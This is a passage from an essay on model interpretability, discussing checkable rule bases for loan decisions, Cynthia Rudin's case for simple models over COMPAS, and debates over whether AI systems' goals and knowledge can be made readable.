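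Others objected to the example because mathematicians had proved a good deal about the procedure, and computers had confirmed the conjecture for every number up to 2⁷¹, which covers any starting number that fits in the usual 64 bits. But the advice does not depend on the example, and it works for a large rule base too.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 rules for refusing loans and approves everyone whom no rule refuses. The rules can mention savings only in the form "savings cover fewer than N months of payments", and each rule must go directly from the facts about an applicant to a refusal. Then having more savings can never turn an approval into a refusal, because any rule that refuses an applicant would also refuse her if she had less saved. A simple program can check that each rule has the required form, so nobody has to read all 10,000 or work out how they interact.

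This gives the manager a limited understanding of the whole system. She can predict which way one change would push the result for every applicant, but she could not predict most individual decisions. The method can also be used with learned models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, mentions models whose designers force the output to rise whenever a chosen factor rises.

Many important properties of a system are hard to prove because they involve concepts that are hard to define. "Never refuse a loan that the applicant can afford" is a short requirement, but nobody can prove that a system meets it without an exact definition of what people can afford. If a neural network estimates affordability, the proof is only as reliable as the network's estimates.

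A similar problem affects another proposal from the replies, to keep a system's goals readable but let its knowledge of the world be inscrutable. One respondent warned that a system with acceptable goals could still behave strangely if it had strange beliefs, such as that it was living in a simulation. Another pointed out that a language model mixes its knowledge and its decision-making in one network, so there is no separate part for people to read, and designers would have to build a different type of system.

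Some properties of programs cannot be proved. Legg shows that, in any formal system of mathematics, there is a level of complexity above which nobody can prove that a particular program can learn all sequences up to that level. For reasonable choices, he puts the level at around 1,000 bits. But his result concerns a program's general ability, and it does not prevent anyone from proving something as specific as the bank's rule about savings.

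### Decisions that need only a few factors

Rudin (2018) argues in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* that people do not necessarily have to choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. She says that when the data consist of meaningful factors, such as age or income, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones.

Her main example is COMPAS, the American courts' score for the risk of reoffending, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that a program learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

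1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. The list needs only age, prior offences and sex, and Rudin treats sex as optional.

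People can question such a list as well as apply it. They can see, for example, that a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences counts as a likely reoffender while a 19-year-old woman with the same record does not, and ask whether this makes sense. They can also see that the list ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it. Officials apparently often make typing errors when entering data for COMPAS, and these are harder to notice among 130 factors whose weights are secret.

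COMPAS is especially relevant to expert systems because experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge, not with a standard learning algorithm. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company disclosed it. It is therefore opaque mostly because the company keeps it secret. But the comparison also suggests that its designers included far more factors than the predictions needed.

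A readable model can even become more accurate, because people notice what is wrong with it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. Different algorithms applied to the same data differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The researchers gained much more by studying the results, finding mistakes in the data and improving the factors the models used. Their most accurate models used only a few factors.

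The comparison with COMPAS shows that a large system may be much more complex than its task requires. But it dates from 2018 and uses data from one county, so it cannot show that every court or lender could manage with three factors. Anyone who argues that accuracy requires an incomprehensible system should first have tried a small one.

### What the disagreement depends on

Rudin and Byrnes have different tasks in mind. A commenter on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* suggests that a model can have far fewer parameters than a neural network if people understand the process well enough to leave out most possibilities, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that there is nothing more to extract from them. Predicting reoffending seems to fit the second condition. Much of what determines whether someone will be arrested in the next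 two years is not in any court record, so a hundred extra factors may add very little.

Language and vision differ from lending. Another person who replied to Byrnes points out that images and sounds reach a computer as huge collections of numbers, and the program has to weigh many small pieces of evidence at once, whereas a lender's system starts from facts that people have already worked out. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major improvements in computer vision, but she thinks designers can make even those networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

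The sides also differ over how much accuracy people should give up for a model they can understand. On the income data that Lal and Mithal used, the neural network beat an ordinary decision tree by 1.1 percentage points. If a lender faced the same gap over a million applications, choosing the tree would mean about 11,000 more mistakes. The lender might accept that in return for being able to find and correct the tree's faults, which could recover some of the loss. Nobody can make a similar trade with a chatbot at present, because no small model comes close to holding a useful conversation.

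Rudin agrees with Suzuki and Wang more than their conclusions suggest. She points out that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, people could use the explanation and discard the model, so she recommends models simple enough to be their own explanations. Suzuki and Wang recommend incomplete explanations because they have in mind tasks for which no such model exists. Their inequality is also consistent with Rudin's recommendation for simple tasks, which don't need long explanations.

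The arguments concern different kinds of understanding. Byrnes and 1a3orn are right that nobody could comprehend everything in a system containing as much knowledge as a language model, whatever its form. Lenat and Marcus want people to be able to check individual answers, which are easier to check in a rule base if its traces are concise. Those who favour restricted construction want guarantees about particular properties. A bank could have checkable answers and such guarantees without anyone being able to predict most of its system's decisions, but it would have to decide which properties matter before its staff wrote the rules.
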